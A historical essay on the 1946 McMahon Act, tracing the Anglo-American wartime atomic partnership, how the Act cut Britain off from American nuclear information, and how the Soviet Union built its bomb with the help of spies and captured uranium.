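# The 1946 McMahon Act and the British and French Atomic Bombs

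## The wartime partnership and what a country needs to build a bomb

The McMahon Act, formally the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, made it a crime under American law to share secret atomic information with any foreign country. It was named after Brien McMahon, the senator who introduced the bill. President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and it took effect on 1 January 1947. The ban applied to Britain, America's partner in building the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, as fully as it did to the Soviet Union.

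The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960. This order suggests that American secrecy may have held back allies more than America's main rival, but the dates can't settle the question because the three countries started from different places. The answer depends largely on what a bomb project needs, which of those things a law can withhold, and how much each country already had in 1946. The question also bears on American limits on allies' access to artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026.

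### What a bomb project needs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. Each split releases neutrons, small particles that split more atoms in a chain reaction. To build a bomb, a country needs fissile material (the uranium-235 or plutonium in which the chain reaction runs), a working weapon design, and the industrial skill to produce the material and the weapon.

Fissile material is the expensive part of building a bomb. On the uranium route, a country starts with natural uranium, which is less than one per cent uranium-235, and raises that share. One method, gaseous diffusion, repeatedly pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Another, electromagnetic separation, uses magnets to sort the atoms by weight. On the plutonium route, a production reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and chemists then extract the plutonium from the used fuel. This extraction,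 called plutonium separation, involves radiation so strong that operators have to run the plant from behind thick concrete.

Both routes require very large factories. One separation building at Hanford, the American plutonium site in Washington State, was 800 feet long, 65 feet wide and 80 feet high, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2013). *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022), a study of Britain's part in the wartime project, puts the workforce at almost 51,000 for Hanford and close to 75,000 for Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee.

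A bomb has to bring its fissile material together fast enough for the chain reaction to release a large amount of energy before the explosion scatters the material. Designing one takes physicists, explosives experts and a good laboratory, but far fewer people than the factories that make the material.

Industrial skill is harder to describe because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a thing and cannot fully write down. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Gowing, 1974), a set of extracts from the official British history, gives an example. Scientists at Harwell, Britain's post-war atomic research centre, developed a way of purifying plutonium that produced a clean, bright piece of metal. When the Windscale factory took over the process, an intermediate product that should have been delicate pink came out a dirty greenish-brown, and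 the first metal was too impure for a bomb. Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the trouble, because Windscale lacked some of the laboratory's equipment. But its industrial workers also had to run a process that scientists had designed to carry out themselves.

A secrecy law can withhold drawings, measurements, operating records and reports, and it can keep foreigners out of the plants where they might pick up the skill. It cannot withhold physics that scientists elsewhere already know, take back what a visitor has learned, or stop another government from building its own factories. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes a post-war split in American opinion between people who thought the United States alone held the secret of the bomb and people who thought there were no scientific secrets left, "just technical and industrial barriers". If the second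 group was right, a secrecy law mainly delays other countries and adds to their expenses, and it has the least effect on those whose people have already done the work.

### From Birmingham to Quebec, 1940 to 1943

Scientists in Britain did a good deal of the work behind the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a six-page memorandum on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Most physicists had assumed that it would take tons of uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls calculated that kilograms would be enough, which made the bomb something a government might build.

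The British government set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, to check the claim. In the autumn of 1940 John Cockcroft, a physicist travelling with a British scientific mission, briefed the Americans on the committee's work and found that they were pursuing a parallel effort with less urgency. In two reports of July 1941, the committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Brown notes that it expected one by the end of 1943. Churchill approved a bomb project that summer under the cover name Tube Alloys. According to Brown, this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb.

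The committee paid much less attention to plutonium. In *The British Mission*, a short history, the British defence official Fakley (1983) attributes this to doubts about whether a plutonium bomb would work and to the large resources that making plutonium seemed to require. The British also did not know how much progress Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, California, had already made on plutonium. The gap mattered later because the bomb Britain tested in 1952 used plutonium.

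For a few months Britain had the stronger bargaining position, and used it badly. In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to send a cool, non-committal reply, which Lee counts among his graver errors in dealing with Washington. The British believed they were ahead. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had also warned him that whoever owned a uranium separation plant could dictate terms to everyone else, and that he did not want to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour. Britain later became dependent on the United States in much the way Cherwell had feared.

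By mid-1942 the United States had overtaken Britain in atomic research. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, told Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset" and urged a merger. The US Army took over the American project, which became known as the Manhattan Project, and put General Leslie Groves in command. Groves imposed strict security, and the two countries' exchange of information shrank to gaseous diffusion and the use of heavy water in reactors.

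*Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces a letter of December 1942 in which James Conant, one of Roosevelt's chief science advisers, argued that the only reason for allies to share military secrets was to help win the current war. Britain was not producing fissile material, he reasoned, so telling the British how to produce it would not help. He proposed to leave them out of work on bomb design, reactors and plutonium. He admitted that Canada might hold back heavy water and uranium ore in return, but he thought the United States could cope with losing the heavy water and probably the ore too. Roosevelt agreed that month to limit what Britain received.

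In February 1943 Churchill (1943), in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, complained that the American War Department wanted to hear about British experiments while refusing any information about its own. British officials also estimated that a separate project would need some 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, with little chance of producing a bomb in time to affect the war in Europe. They decided to approach the Americans again.

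Roosevelt gave way in the summer of 1943. On 20 July he told his officials to renew the exchange of information with Britain, and on 19 August he and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged the two projects. Lee presents the agreement as a trade in which Churchill accepted an American commander for the Normandy landings. That concession may have smoothed the meeting, but Roosevelt had ordered the exchange renewed a month earlier.

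Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives the full text of the agreement. The British and American governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it without each other's consent. Churchill gave up any claim to post-war commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme, share out scarce materials and settle disputes over the agreement's meaning. Churchill explained in a letter to the Canadian prime minister, now held by Cambridge University Library, that Canada got its seat because of its role in the project.

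The clauses on information did the most to shape what Britain learned. They provided for "full and effective interchange" between people doing scientific research on the same parts of the subject. But the two sides would exchange information on the design, construction and operation of large plants only under special arrangements, made case by case, where this would speed up the bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, argues in a comment on Wellerstein's article that this was just the wording Groves needed to withhold information. Groves had not welcomed the Quebec meeting. In an interview preserved by Voices of the Manhattan Project, he recalled rushing out a progress report beforehand for fear that "we might get stung badly".

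Both governments kept the agreement secret. Congress did not learn of it until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), and the UK Parliament treaty record shows that Britain did not publish the text until 1954.

### What British scientists could learn

When the exchange resumed, Groves's progress report astonished the British. Fakley reports that the American estimate of total cost already exceeded a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds that year. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and head of the British mission, concluded that Britain should drop any wartime project of its own and send its scientists to America.

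At Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory in New Mexico, the British team eventually numbered 19. Several were refugees from continental Europe, including Frisch, Peierls, Joseph Rotblat and Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union. Groves first wanted the team to work as a separate group, but the laboratory soon spread them across its divisions, and Fakley counts six who became heads of joint groups. William Penney, who later ran Britain's own weapon programme, studied the effects of the explosions and sat on the committee that chose the Japanese targets. The only large area closed to the team was the preparation, chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium.

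In New York the British worked on gaseous diffusion, a field they knew well. A party of about fifteen arrived in December 1943 to advise on the American plant, and most of them went home within weeks. A few stayed on with the company designing the plant, but Britain had withdrawn them all by the autumn of 1944. The collaboration at Berkeley went much better. The British team there grew to about 35 people and joined fully in Lawrence's work on electromagnetic separation, with access to the Oak Ridge plant that used the method.

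Britain and Canada ran the Montreal laboratory themselves. Its scientists, several of them French, designed a heavy-water reactor, which Canada built at Chalk River in Ontario. Groves let them have data from American research reactors, but nothing from the Hanford production reactors and nothing about plutonium. They also received a few rods of used fuel from an American reactor. After the war, a British team in Canada extracted 20 milligrams of plutonium from four such rods and, according to Gowing, used it to work out an industrial separation process.

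Hanford stayed almost completely closed to the British. Wellerstein writes that Chadwick visited once, and that the British nevertheless learned a lot about plutonium at Los Alamos. This fits with Fakley's account if one separates using plutonium from making it. At Los Alamos the British could learn how a plutonium bomb worked, but not how to run a production reactor, separate the plutonium or turn it into pure metal. Lee adds that the Manhattan Project's division of work into sealed compartments left even their design knowledge in fragments. So Britain came out of the war strong on design but weak on the plutonium industry, and it most needed American help with industrial know-how. Arneson's later State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, lists this know-how and raw materials as what the British had to obtain for their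 own programme.

Historians disagree about how much Britain gave in return. Lee quotes the Manhattan Project's official history, which called the British contribution "in no sense vital" and its engineering side "practically nil". Groves praised the British warmly in August 1945 but in his memoirs called their help merely useful. But the publisher's summary of Ferenc Szasz's *British scientists and the Manhattan Project* calls their work at Los Alamos "vital to the completion of the project". Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division there, thought that the final weapon might well have been less efficient without them. Fakley doubts that anyone can measure the contribution objectively. He was hardly neutral, since he worked for the Ministry of Defence and Penney edited his text.

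Lee argues that the United States would have built the bomb without British help, but perhaps not by August 1945, and that the British mattered more than their numbers suggest. This position seems the most defensible. Early British work also helped persuade the Americans to start in earnest. The benefit to Britain, which Fakley calls considerable, is much less disputed, and it is what matters for judging the effect of later secrecy.

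### The Hyde Park promise

The Quebec Agreement dealt with winning the war and left postwar arrangements mostly unsettled. Churchill tried to settle them in September 1944, when he visited Roosevelt at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State. They initialled an aide-mémoire, a short note of their conversation, agreeing to continue full collaboration on atomic energy, for both military and commercial purposes, after the defeat of Japan until both sides agreed to end it. They also rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to put it under international control. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) includes a paragraph ordering enquiries into the activities of Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been urging both leaders towards openness.

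On paper this was everything Britain wanted, but it was a private understanding between Roosevelt and Churchill, and Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. A note on the British copy records that Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, received a copy to pass on to Cherwell, so Brown slightly overstates the secrecy in writing that Roosevelt never disclosed the agreement to any member of his government. Still, the officials who handled atomic policy seem to have known nothing of it. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had already worried in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that Roosevelt was reaching his views on the subject "without adequate review of the various possibilities".

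When a British representative raised the aide-mémoire at the Combined Policy Committee in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask London for one. In July Churchill sent him a photograph of the British text, which a trusted officer had brought out by air (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*). Groves still doubted that the document was genuine. The American original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone had apparently filed it there thinking that "Tube Alloys" had to do with naval guns.

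The wartime Quebec Agreement was still in operation on 4 July 1945, when Britain gave the formal consent the agreement required for using the bomb against Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes this step as underappreciated. Truman signed the McMahon Act thirteen months later.

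## What the McMahon Act prohibited and how Britain came to be covered

The McMahon Act, which cut Britain off, began as an answer to the domestic question of whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic programme after the war. In October 1945 two members of Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, drafted by War Department lawyers. It would have created a powerful administrator, who could be a serving officer. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, partly because they did not want the Army to stay in charge and partly because it set prison terms of up to ten years for security breaches.

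Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who chaired the Senate's special committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival to the Army's bill on 20 December 1945. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, describes it as something the scientists might have written themselves. It put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge and originally had no secrecy provisions. Truman had already stopped supporting the Army's bill. On 1 February 1946 he wrote to McMahon that the subject was urgent and praised the committee's hearings, according to an archive's summary of the letter in *Pages 37-38 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. Confidential File* (2023).

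### How the secrecy clauses got into the bill

Two weeks later a spy scandal changed the mood. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of a spy ring in Canada, and in February General Groves leaked the story to the press. McMahon called a closed session of his committee to hear Groves, the Secretary of State and the director of the FBI. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal laboratory, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. British police arrested Nunn May in early March.

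According to Wellerstein, the ring did not worry Groves much, because he had kept the Canadians out of everything he thought important. But the scandal badly hurt the people arguing against secrecy. In April the committee rewrote the bill, adding a Military Liaison Committee that gave the armed forces an official voice in the new Atomic Energy Commission. It also changed the title of section 10 from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and introduced a new legal category there, restricted data.

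Wellerstein calls the clause the last of several awkward drafts. Its drafters wanted the Commission to be able to enforce secrecy without making anything secret in itself, but the clause made everything inside the category secret by law from the start, and the Commission could only release it. This was stricter than the Army's bill, under which atomic secrets would have followed ordinary military rules. The scientists had fought that bill hard, but most did not fight the new clause. Their movement had lost momentum, and they cared most about keeping the military from running the programme.

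The committee would likely have tightened the bill somewhat even without Nunn May's case, because McMahon's strongest opponents in Congress had always thought it too lax on security. The April changes satisfied most of them, along with the War Department. The case probably better explains how far the committee went. It showed that secrets could escape through an ally's scientist in an ally's laboratory.

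The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 1 June 1946. In the House of Representatives, members added FBI investigations for everyone with access to restricted data and made death the maximum penalty for betraying it. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill there, argued against the supporters of secrecy that America's lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that free scientific exchange could keep the country ahead in research. The House approved the bill by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July. Negotiators from the two chambers kept the FBI investigations and the death penalty but removed most of the House's other additions, and Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

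The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes the Act as continuing the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information. The Act was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information, and it made these wartime controls permanent.

### What the Act prohibited

Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) defined restricted data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Commission decided it could publish without harming national security. The definition applied regardless of who had done the work, and British scientists still in the United States lost access even to papers they had written days earlier.

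Anyone who passed on restricted data "with intent to secure an advantage to any foreign nation" faced up to 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine. A court could impose life imprisonment or death only if the jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States. Someone who passed on the data without either intent, but with reason to believe that a foreign nation would benefit, faced up to 10 years and a $10,000 fine. Trying to acquire the data to help a foreign nation carried the same penalties as passing it on for that purpose. Prosecutions required the Attorney General's express direction.

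The section covered Britain because it applied to "any foreign nation" and did not distinguish allies from enemies. An American engineer who privately explained the Hanford reactors to a British colleague, so that Britain could build its own, would have committed much the same offence as someone helping the Soviet Union. His better motives would have ruled out execution or a life sentence, but he could still have been convicted.

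Section 10 also restricted exchanges between governments. It allowed "no exchange of information with other nations" on the use of atomic energy for "industrial purposes" until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards against its destructive use were in place. The phrase "industrial purposes" does not obviously cover the design of a bomb. When Congress replaced the Act in 1954, it used the broader phrase "no exchange of Restricted Data with other nations", as the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* show, and added an exception for exchanges that the new law authorised.

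Under the 1946 text, weapons data fell instead under the Commission's general duty to control restricted data for "the common defense and security", backed by the criminal penalties. This gave officials some room for interpretation. Robert Lovett, the number two at the State Department, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the Commission, that the government would judge each exchange with Britain by how far it promoted American national security (Lovett, 1948, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*). He added that the arrangement seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". It covered nine areas of information, and Arneson admits that the United States interpreted even these more narrowly than the British wanted, citing the Act as the reason. So the Act was less absolute than its reputation, but its flexibility depended on American interests.

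The limits on materials were stricter. Section 5 made it illegal to export fissile material and barred the Commission from distributing any to a foreign government. Exporting uranium or thorium required a licence, except in very small amounts. The section also prohibited anyone from engaging, "directly or indirectly", in the production of fissile material outside the United States. Read literally, this would have stopped an American company from running a plutonium plant for Britain, even if the company used no secret information.

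Under Section 8, any later treaty that the Senate approved, or international agreement that Congress approved, would override conflicting parts of the Act. The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park aide-mémoire did not qualify because they predated the Act and had never gone to Congress. In October 1951, *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the government to share certain restricted data with other nations if the President approved and the Joint Committee was informed. Broader sharing with Britain required further amendments in 1954 and 1958.

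### Cooperation failed before the law passed

By August 1946 the Americans had been withholding most of their atomic information from the British for nearly a year. Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in July 1945, recalled that when the war ended the Americans told the British that the supply would stop until the two governments had made new arrangements. He went to Washington that November to make them. Truman had recently said publicly that Britain, Canada and the United States were in "equal partnership" on the development of atomic energy, and a speaker in the House of Commons was still appealing to that phrase in 1951 (Hansard).

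The visit produced two documents that were hard to reconcile. On 15 November Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, issued a declaration calling for a United Nations commission to control atomic energy. Truman read it at a news conference with congressional leaders present, according to the Truman Library (1945). The declaration offered to share information on industrial uses with other countries once enforceable safeguards existed. The next day the three men signed a private memorandum in which they said they wanted "full and effective cooperation" among their governments.

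Section 1 of the Act included a programme for sharing industrial information on a reciprocal basis "as soon as effective and enforceable safeguards" could be devised. Congress took this almost word for word from the public document Attlee had signed on 15 November. Attlee plainly did not think the condition applied to Britain, because the private memorandum promised more, but members of Congress had only the public document.

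Officials then tried to turn the private memorandum into an agreement. In December the Combined Policy Committee asked a sub-committee to draft one to replace the Quebec Agreement. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* show that the members planned an executive agreement, which, unlike a treaty, would not need the Senate's consent. The American draft provided for full and effective exchange of the information each country needed for its programme.

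The American members of the committee then found a problem with their own draft. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter required governments to register new agreements with the UN, which would publish them. The Americans thought a public bargain among three countries would damage the talks on international control. In April 1946 the British proposed recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans, with Canadian support, replied that this would still change the Quebec arrangements, so they would have to report it.

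The legal difficulty was real, but the American members probably had a bigger concern. Britain had meanwhile announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans doubted that they should help put plutonium plants in a country that would be so exposed to attack in another war. On 15 April the committee reached complete deadlock, six weeks before the Senate voted on McMahon's bill.

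In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs that newspapers ran in 1956, Truman gives his side of the argument that followed. Attlee cabled him on 16 April that "full and effective cooperation" had to mean at least a full interchange of information and a fair division of material. Attlee argued that Britain should have the engineering knowledge gained during the war, because it was in American hands only as a result of the two countries' agreement to build the big plants in the United States.

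Truman replied on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to supply plant designs after the war, and that the phrase in the November memorandum was "very general". He wrote that nobody had told him it was meant to cover building plants: "Had that been done, I would not have signed the memorandum." He also thought helping Britain build a plant would be "exceedingly unwise", because he did not want people to say that the United States had called for international control and then made a private deal to spread atomic plants.

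Attlee asked King to back the British reading, but King declined and had his embassy send the State Department a letter that interpreted the agreement only by example. The examples were that Canada had given the Americans full information on all its atomic work and that an American official was stationed permanently at the Chalk River plant. Dean Acheson, then acting secretary of state, told Truman that the letter was a way of escaping the question (Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*). But the examples describe a country that took the word "full" literally, so the letter supports Attlee's reading more than King may have intended.

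Attlee tried again on 7 June with a long cable. He wrote that British scientists had been among the first to explore the bomb, and that Britain had put its effort into the American project, confident that it could use the results. He added that cooperation on uranium, which benefited the Americans, was continuing as before. "Why, then, should we abandon all further pooling of information?" he asked. Truman did not reply immediately because Congress had not finished with the bill. Eight months later, British and American officials were still discussing what his answer might be.

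The Act therefore did not start the breakdown. In a dissertation on British atomic policy in these years, Roitto (2015) finds that the Americans were already reluctant to continue cooperating and seem to have used the atomic question to strengthen their own position in the post-war world. Roger Makins, the British diplomat who handled the subject in Washington, more or less conceded that the Act was not the original cause. In early 1947 he reminded Acheson that the United States had not exchanged information even when it was free to. He suggested that the Americans treat the Act as covering only developments since its passage, which would have let them share all information from the war. Acheson recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that he could see no possible legal basis for this.

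Their conversation shows how the Act made it harder for American officials to help Britain. In 1946 the refusal was the administration's own policy, which it could have changed. By 1947 Makins believed that Vannevar Bush and David Lilienthal, the new Commission's chairman, favoured more exchange on the military side, but any help now had to comply with a criminal statute, and officials had to answer for it to a committee of Congress.

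### Why Congress made no exception for Britain

Most members of Congress did not know there was a promise to keep, because the Quebec Agreement was still secret when they voted. Several of their advisers on atomic energy did know about it. Groves and Sir John Anderson had signed a working paper for its replacement on 16 November 1945, and Groves testified before McMahon's committee twelve days later (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945). The British kept quiet too, and in May 1946 Attlee told the other Commonwealth prime ministers not to reveal that they had even discussed atomic energy, because his talks with Washington were delicate (*Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers*, 1946).

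McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." This remark is often the main evidence that Britain was excluded because of American ignorance, but it deserves some suspicion. McMahon was speaking six years after the Act passed, to the man who had signed the agreement. When the Joint Committee learned of the agreement in May 1947, the clause requiring British consent before the United States could use the bomb angered its members. They pressed Truman to remove it, and the two governments dropped the clause in January 1948, along with most of the rest of the agreement. Lovett spoke then of "mysterious under-cover arrangements" from the war, which suggests he did not see the agreement as a debt to be honoured.

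Senators who had sat on McMahon's original committee were no more generous in July 1949, when the administration proposed closer cooperation with Britain. Bourke Hickenlooper said that any plan to give away American secrets was "offensive" to him and against the law. Eugene Millikin thought the United States held all the aces and should play them, according to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949). Both men knew about the Quebec Agreement by then. If they had known in 1946, Britain might have won a narrow exception, perhaps for basic science or exchanging technical advice, but one broad enough to cover plutonium plants seems unlikely.

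Truman wrote in his memoirs that it was apparent by June 1946 that any bill Congress passed would "seriously hamper and restrict" cooperation with the British. He does not mention asking for an exception. He had little reason to spend political effort on one, because he had already refused the kind of help Britain most needed in his April cable.

### The case for the Act and the British complaint

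The Act's supporters had a better case than its effect on Britain suggests. The Act took the bomb programme away from the Army, as most of the scientists had wanted. Refusing to share with any country until safeguards were in place was at least consistent, since the United States was asking every country to accept inspection and international control and could not easily do so while supplying plants to a favoured ally. Each additional country with the information was also another place from which it could leak, as the Nunn May case had just shown.

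The ban would end when Congress found that international safeguards worked, but hardly anyone close to the subject expected this soon. Attlee told the Commonwealth prime ministers that he was inclined to be sceptical of an international inspectorate, according to the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). By September 1946 Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator at the UN, was telling Truman that international control was nowhere in sight.

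On whether the United States had broken a promise, Truman read the Quebec Agreement correctly, and Attlee had to stretch its clauses on large plants to argue otherwise. But the British were right that the Hyde Park aide-mémoire promised collaboration after the war, and Truman's April cable, as he printed it, does not address that document.

Britain had a strong moral claim, but its legal claim was weak because Roosevelt had made the promise privately, without Congress, and a later Congress could pass a law that ignored it. British officials might have done better to press for a public agreement or a treaty in 1944 or 1945, when the partnership was at its most popular. But that would have meant publishing terms that many senators would have hated, such as Britain's say over the use of the bomb.

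### What the law could not reach

The British who had worked at Los Alamos took their knowledge home. When Acheson asked Makins in 1947 whether he wanted exchange on the construction, dropping and detonation of bombs, Makins said yes, but he thought the British already knew as much as the Americans about these subjects. Makins was bargaining, and it suited him to make the exchange look equal, but his claim fits with how deeply the British had joined in the design work.

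Makins was more modest about production. He wanted help with some twelve or fourteen obstacles, most of them at Chalk River, and admitted that they were mainly matters of know-how. He said none would stop the British or Canadian programmes in the long run, but each might delay a particular operation by six months or more. This is a useful early estimate of how much American secrecy could delay a country that already had the science. Because Makins wanted the help, he had some reason to make the delays sound serious, but also some reason to make the request sound small.

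The Act also did not restrict information that had already been published. In August 1945 the US Army had released an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, and in March 1946 the Manhattan Project set up a system for declassifying more. The Act directed the Commission to encourage the spread of basic scientific information. In practice, secrecy still affected unclassified research. Makins complained that British scientists could not join unclassified work on cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, at the University of California, because others there were doing classified work.

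The Act's new penalties for espionage could deter future spies, but the most damaging spies had already passed on what they knew. In December 1946 the American codebreaker Meredith Gardner decrypted a 1944 Soviet cable that listed scientists working at Los Alamos. On Christmas Day, a week before the Act took effect, Soviet scientists started up their first reactor in Moscow.

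## The Soviet Union: how the main rival got past the secrecy

On Christmas Day 1946, Soviet scientists started up a reactor in Moscow with about 45 tons of uranium, much of it from stocks that Soviet teams had found in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the Soviet bomb project, had by then read thousands of pages of stolen American and British documents. He also had the US government's published account of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

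Whether American secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, its main target, depends on how much spies helped the Soviet bomb project and what slowed the project down.

### Soviet physics and the shock of Hiroshima

Soviet physicists realized without the help of spies that a bomb might work. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a uranium bomb would need kilograms of material rather than tons, as Frisch and Peierls had found in Birmingham. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet pair worked from a paper Peierls had openly published the year before. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped most of this research.

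That autumn Moscow received the findings of Britain's MAUD Committee, at about the same time as American scientists. The source was John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Nothing came of this at first. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the information from his British agents was a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, and Kurchatov took charge of it early the next year. In April 1944 his laboratory still had only 74 employees, 25 of them scientists, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001). As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking Stalin for only about 400 more people.

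Hiroshima led Stalin to make the Soviet bomb project a priority. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he signed a decree that put Beria at the head of a special committee with power over every ministry. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

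For almost four years the Soviet leaders had good intelligence about the bomb but committed very little to building one. Seeing it work persuaded them to commit more. Ord explains that before 1945 a government could spend a fortune and end up with nothing, whereas afterwards it knew that enough effort would produce a weapon. The United States revealed this to everyone when it used the bomb, and no secrecy law could have prevented that.

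### What the spies passed on

In July 1943 Kurchatov reviewed 237 stolen reports from the United States, including 29 on gaseous diffusion, 29 on graphite reactors and 14 on plutonium and a related element. Ord describes them as abstracts or summaries from an unidentified physicist code-named Perseus. Another batch, in 1944, ran to about 3,000 pages.

The Soviets' most important source was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and communist who joined the British project in 1941 and volunteered its secrets to them. He went to New York with the British mission in December 1943. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he became one of three Britons with complete access to the work on gaseous diffusion at Columbia University. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he worked under Hans Bethe, who later said that Fuchs "knew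 everything we did".

From Los Alamos, Fuchs told the Soviets about a property of plutonium that they could not have discovered themselves, because they had no samples to measure. Holloway considers this intelligence very important because the property affected how a plutonium bomb had to work. In September 1945 Fuchs reported how fast the United States was producing fissile material. By October Beria had a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive.

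Other people at Los Alamos passed on overlapping information. In October 1944 Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, described the plutonium bomb and ways of purifying plutonium. David Greenglass, an American machinist, supplied sketches of the bomb's explosive parts. The Joint Committee's staff thought little of the sketches compared with Fuchs's data, and noted that the Soviets once asked Greenglass for a mathematical formula he could not provide. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another American spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019, but were still waiting for files that would show exactly what he had worked on.

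### Checking the stolen work

In a letter quoted by Carnegie Corporation (1995), Kurchatov told Mikhail Pervukhin, the official who supervised him, that this material let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. But he also worried that the Americans or British had planted it to mislead Soviet scientists.

Khariton, who became the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, later wrote that his laboratory needed many experiments and calculations to establish that the American design was genuine. He and Kurchatov then decided to copy it. Khariton argued in the 1990s that this was the right choice because speed mattered more than originality and the project could not risk a failed first test. The scientists also had personal reasons for caution. A story circulated that Beria had listed who would be imprisoned and who would be shot if the test failed. Holloway doubts the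 list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

Soviet secrecy made the checking harder. Kurchatov shared the documents with only a few people and could not tell his staff why he preferred one approach to another, so they had to derive and test results for themselves even when he already had the answer. Some assumed that a second Soviet team was working on the same problem. Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition, which Holloway traces partly to the stolen papers. Beria's distrust added more checks. When a scientist showed him a piece of plutonium, he asked, "How do I know it's plutonium?"

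Kurchatov could check the spies' information against the Smyth Report, the official history of the Manhattan Project. Groves had commissioned it because he expected scientists to talk once the war ended, and he wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what they could be prosecuted for revealing. The Army published it on 12 August 1945, and Soviet officials had a translation by the end of the year. It described reactors, plutonium and the methods of enriching uranium, but left out how the plutonium bomb worked.

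Shamberg credits the report with the Soviet decision to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. This probably gives it too much credit, because Kurchatov had already concluded from the stolen reports of 1943 that diffusion was the main American method. Ord's view that the report mostly confirmed what the Soviets knew from unreliable sources fits better. However, the Army accidentally drew attention to a problem that could choke a reactor by removing a sentence about it from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two printings line by line, noticed the omission and concluded that the problem must be important.

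### Uranium and factories

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. Its mines in Central Asia employed 565 people that April, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore down from the mountains. Groves was trying to stop the Soviet Union from getting uranium elsewhere. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that they were about to hand over to the Soviet Union. But Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tons that the Americans had missed. Kurchatov estimated that this uranium saved a year on his first reactor.

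Later reactors needed far more uranium, and most of it came from Eastern Europe, above all from deposits in East Germany that the Soviets identified in 1946. According to Shamberg, the Central Asian mines yielded 66 tons of uranium in 1947 and Eastern Europe yielded 209. By 1949 the figures were 200 and 979.

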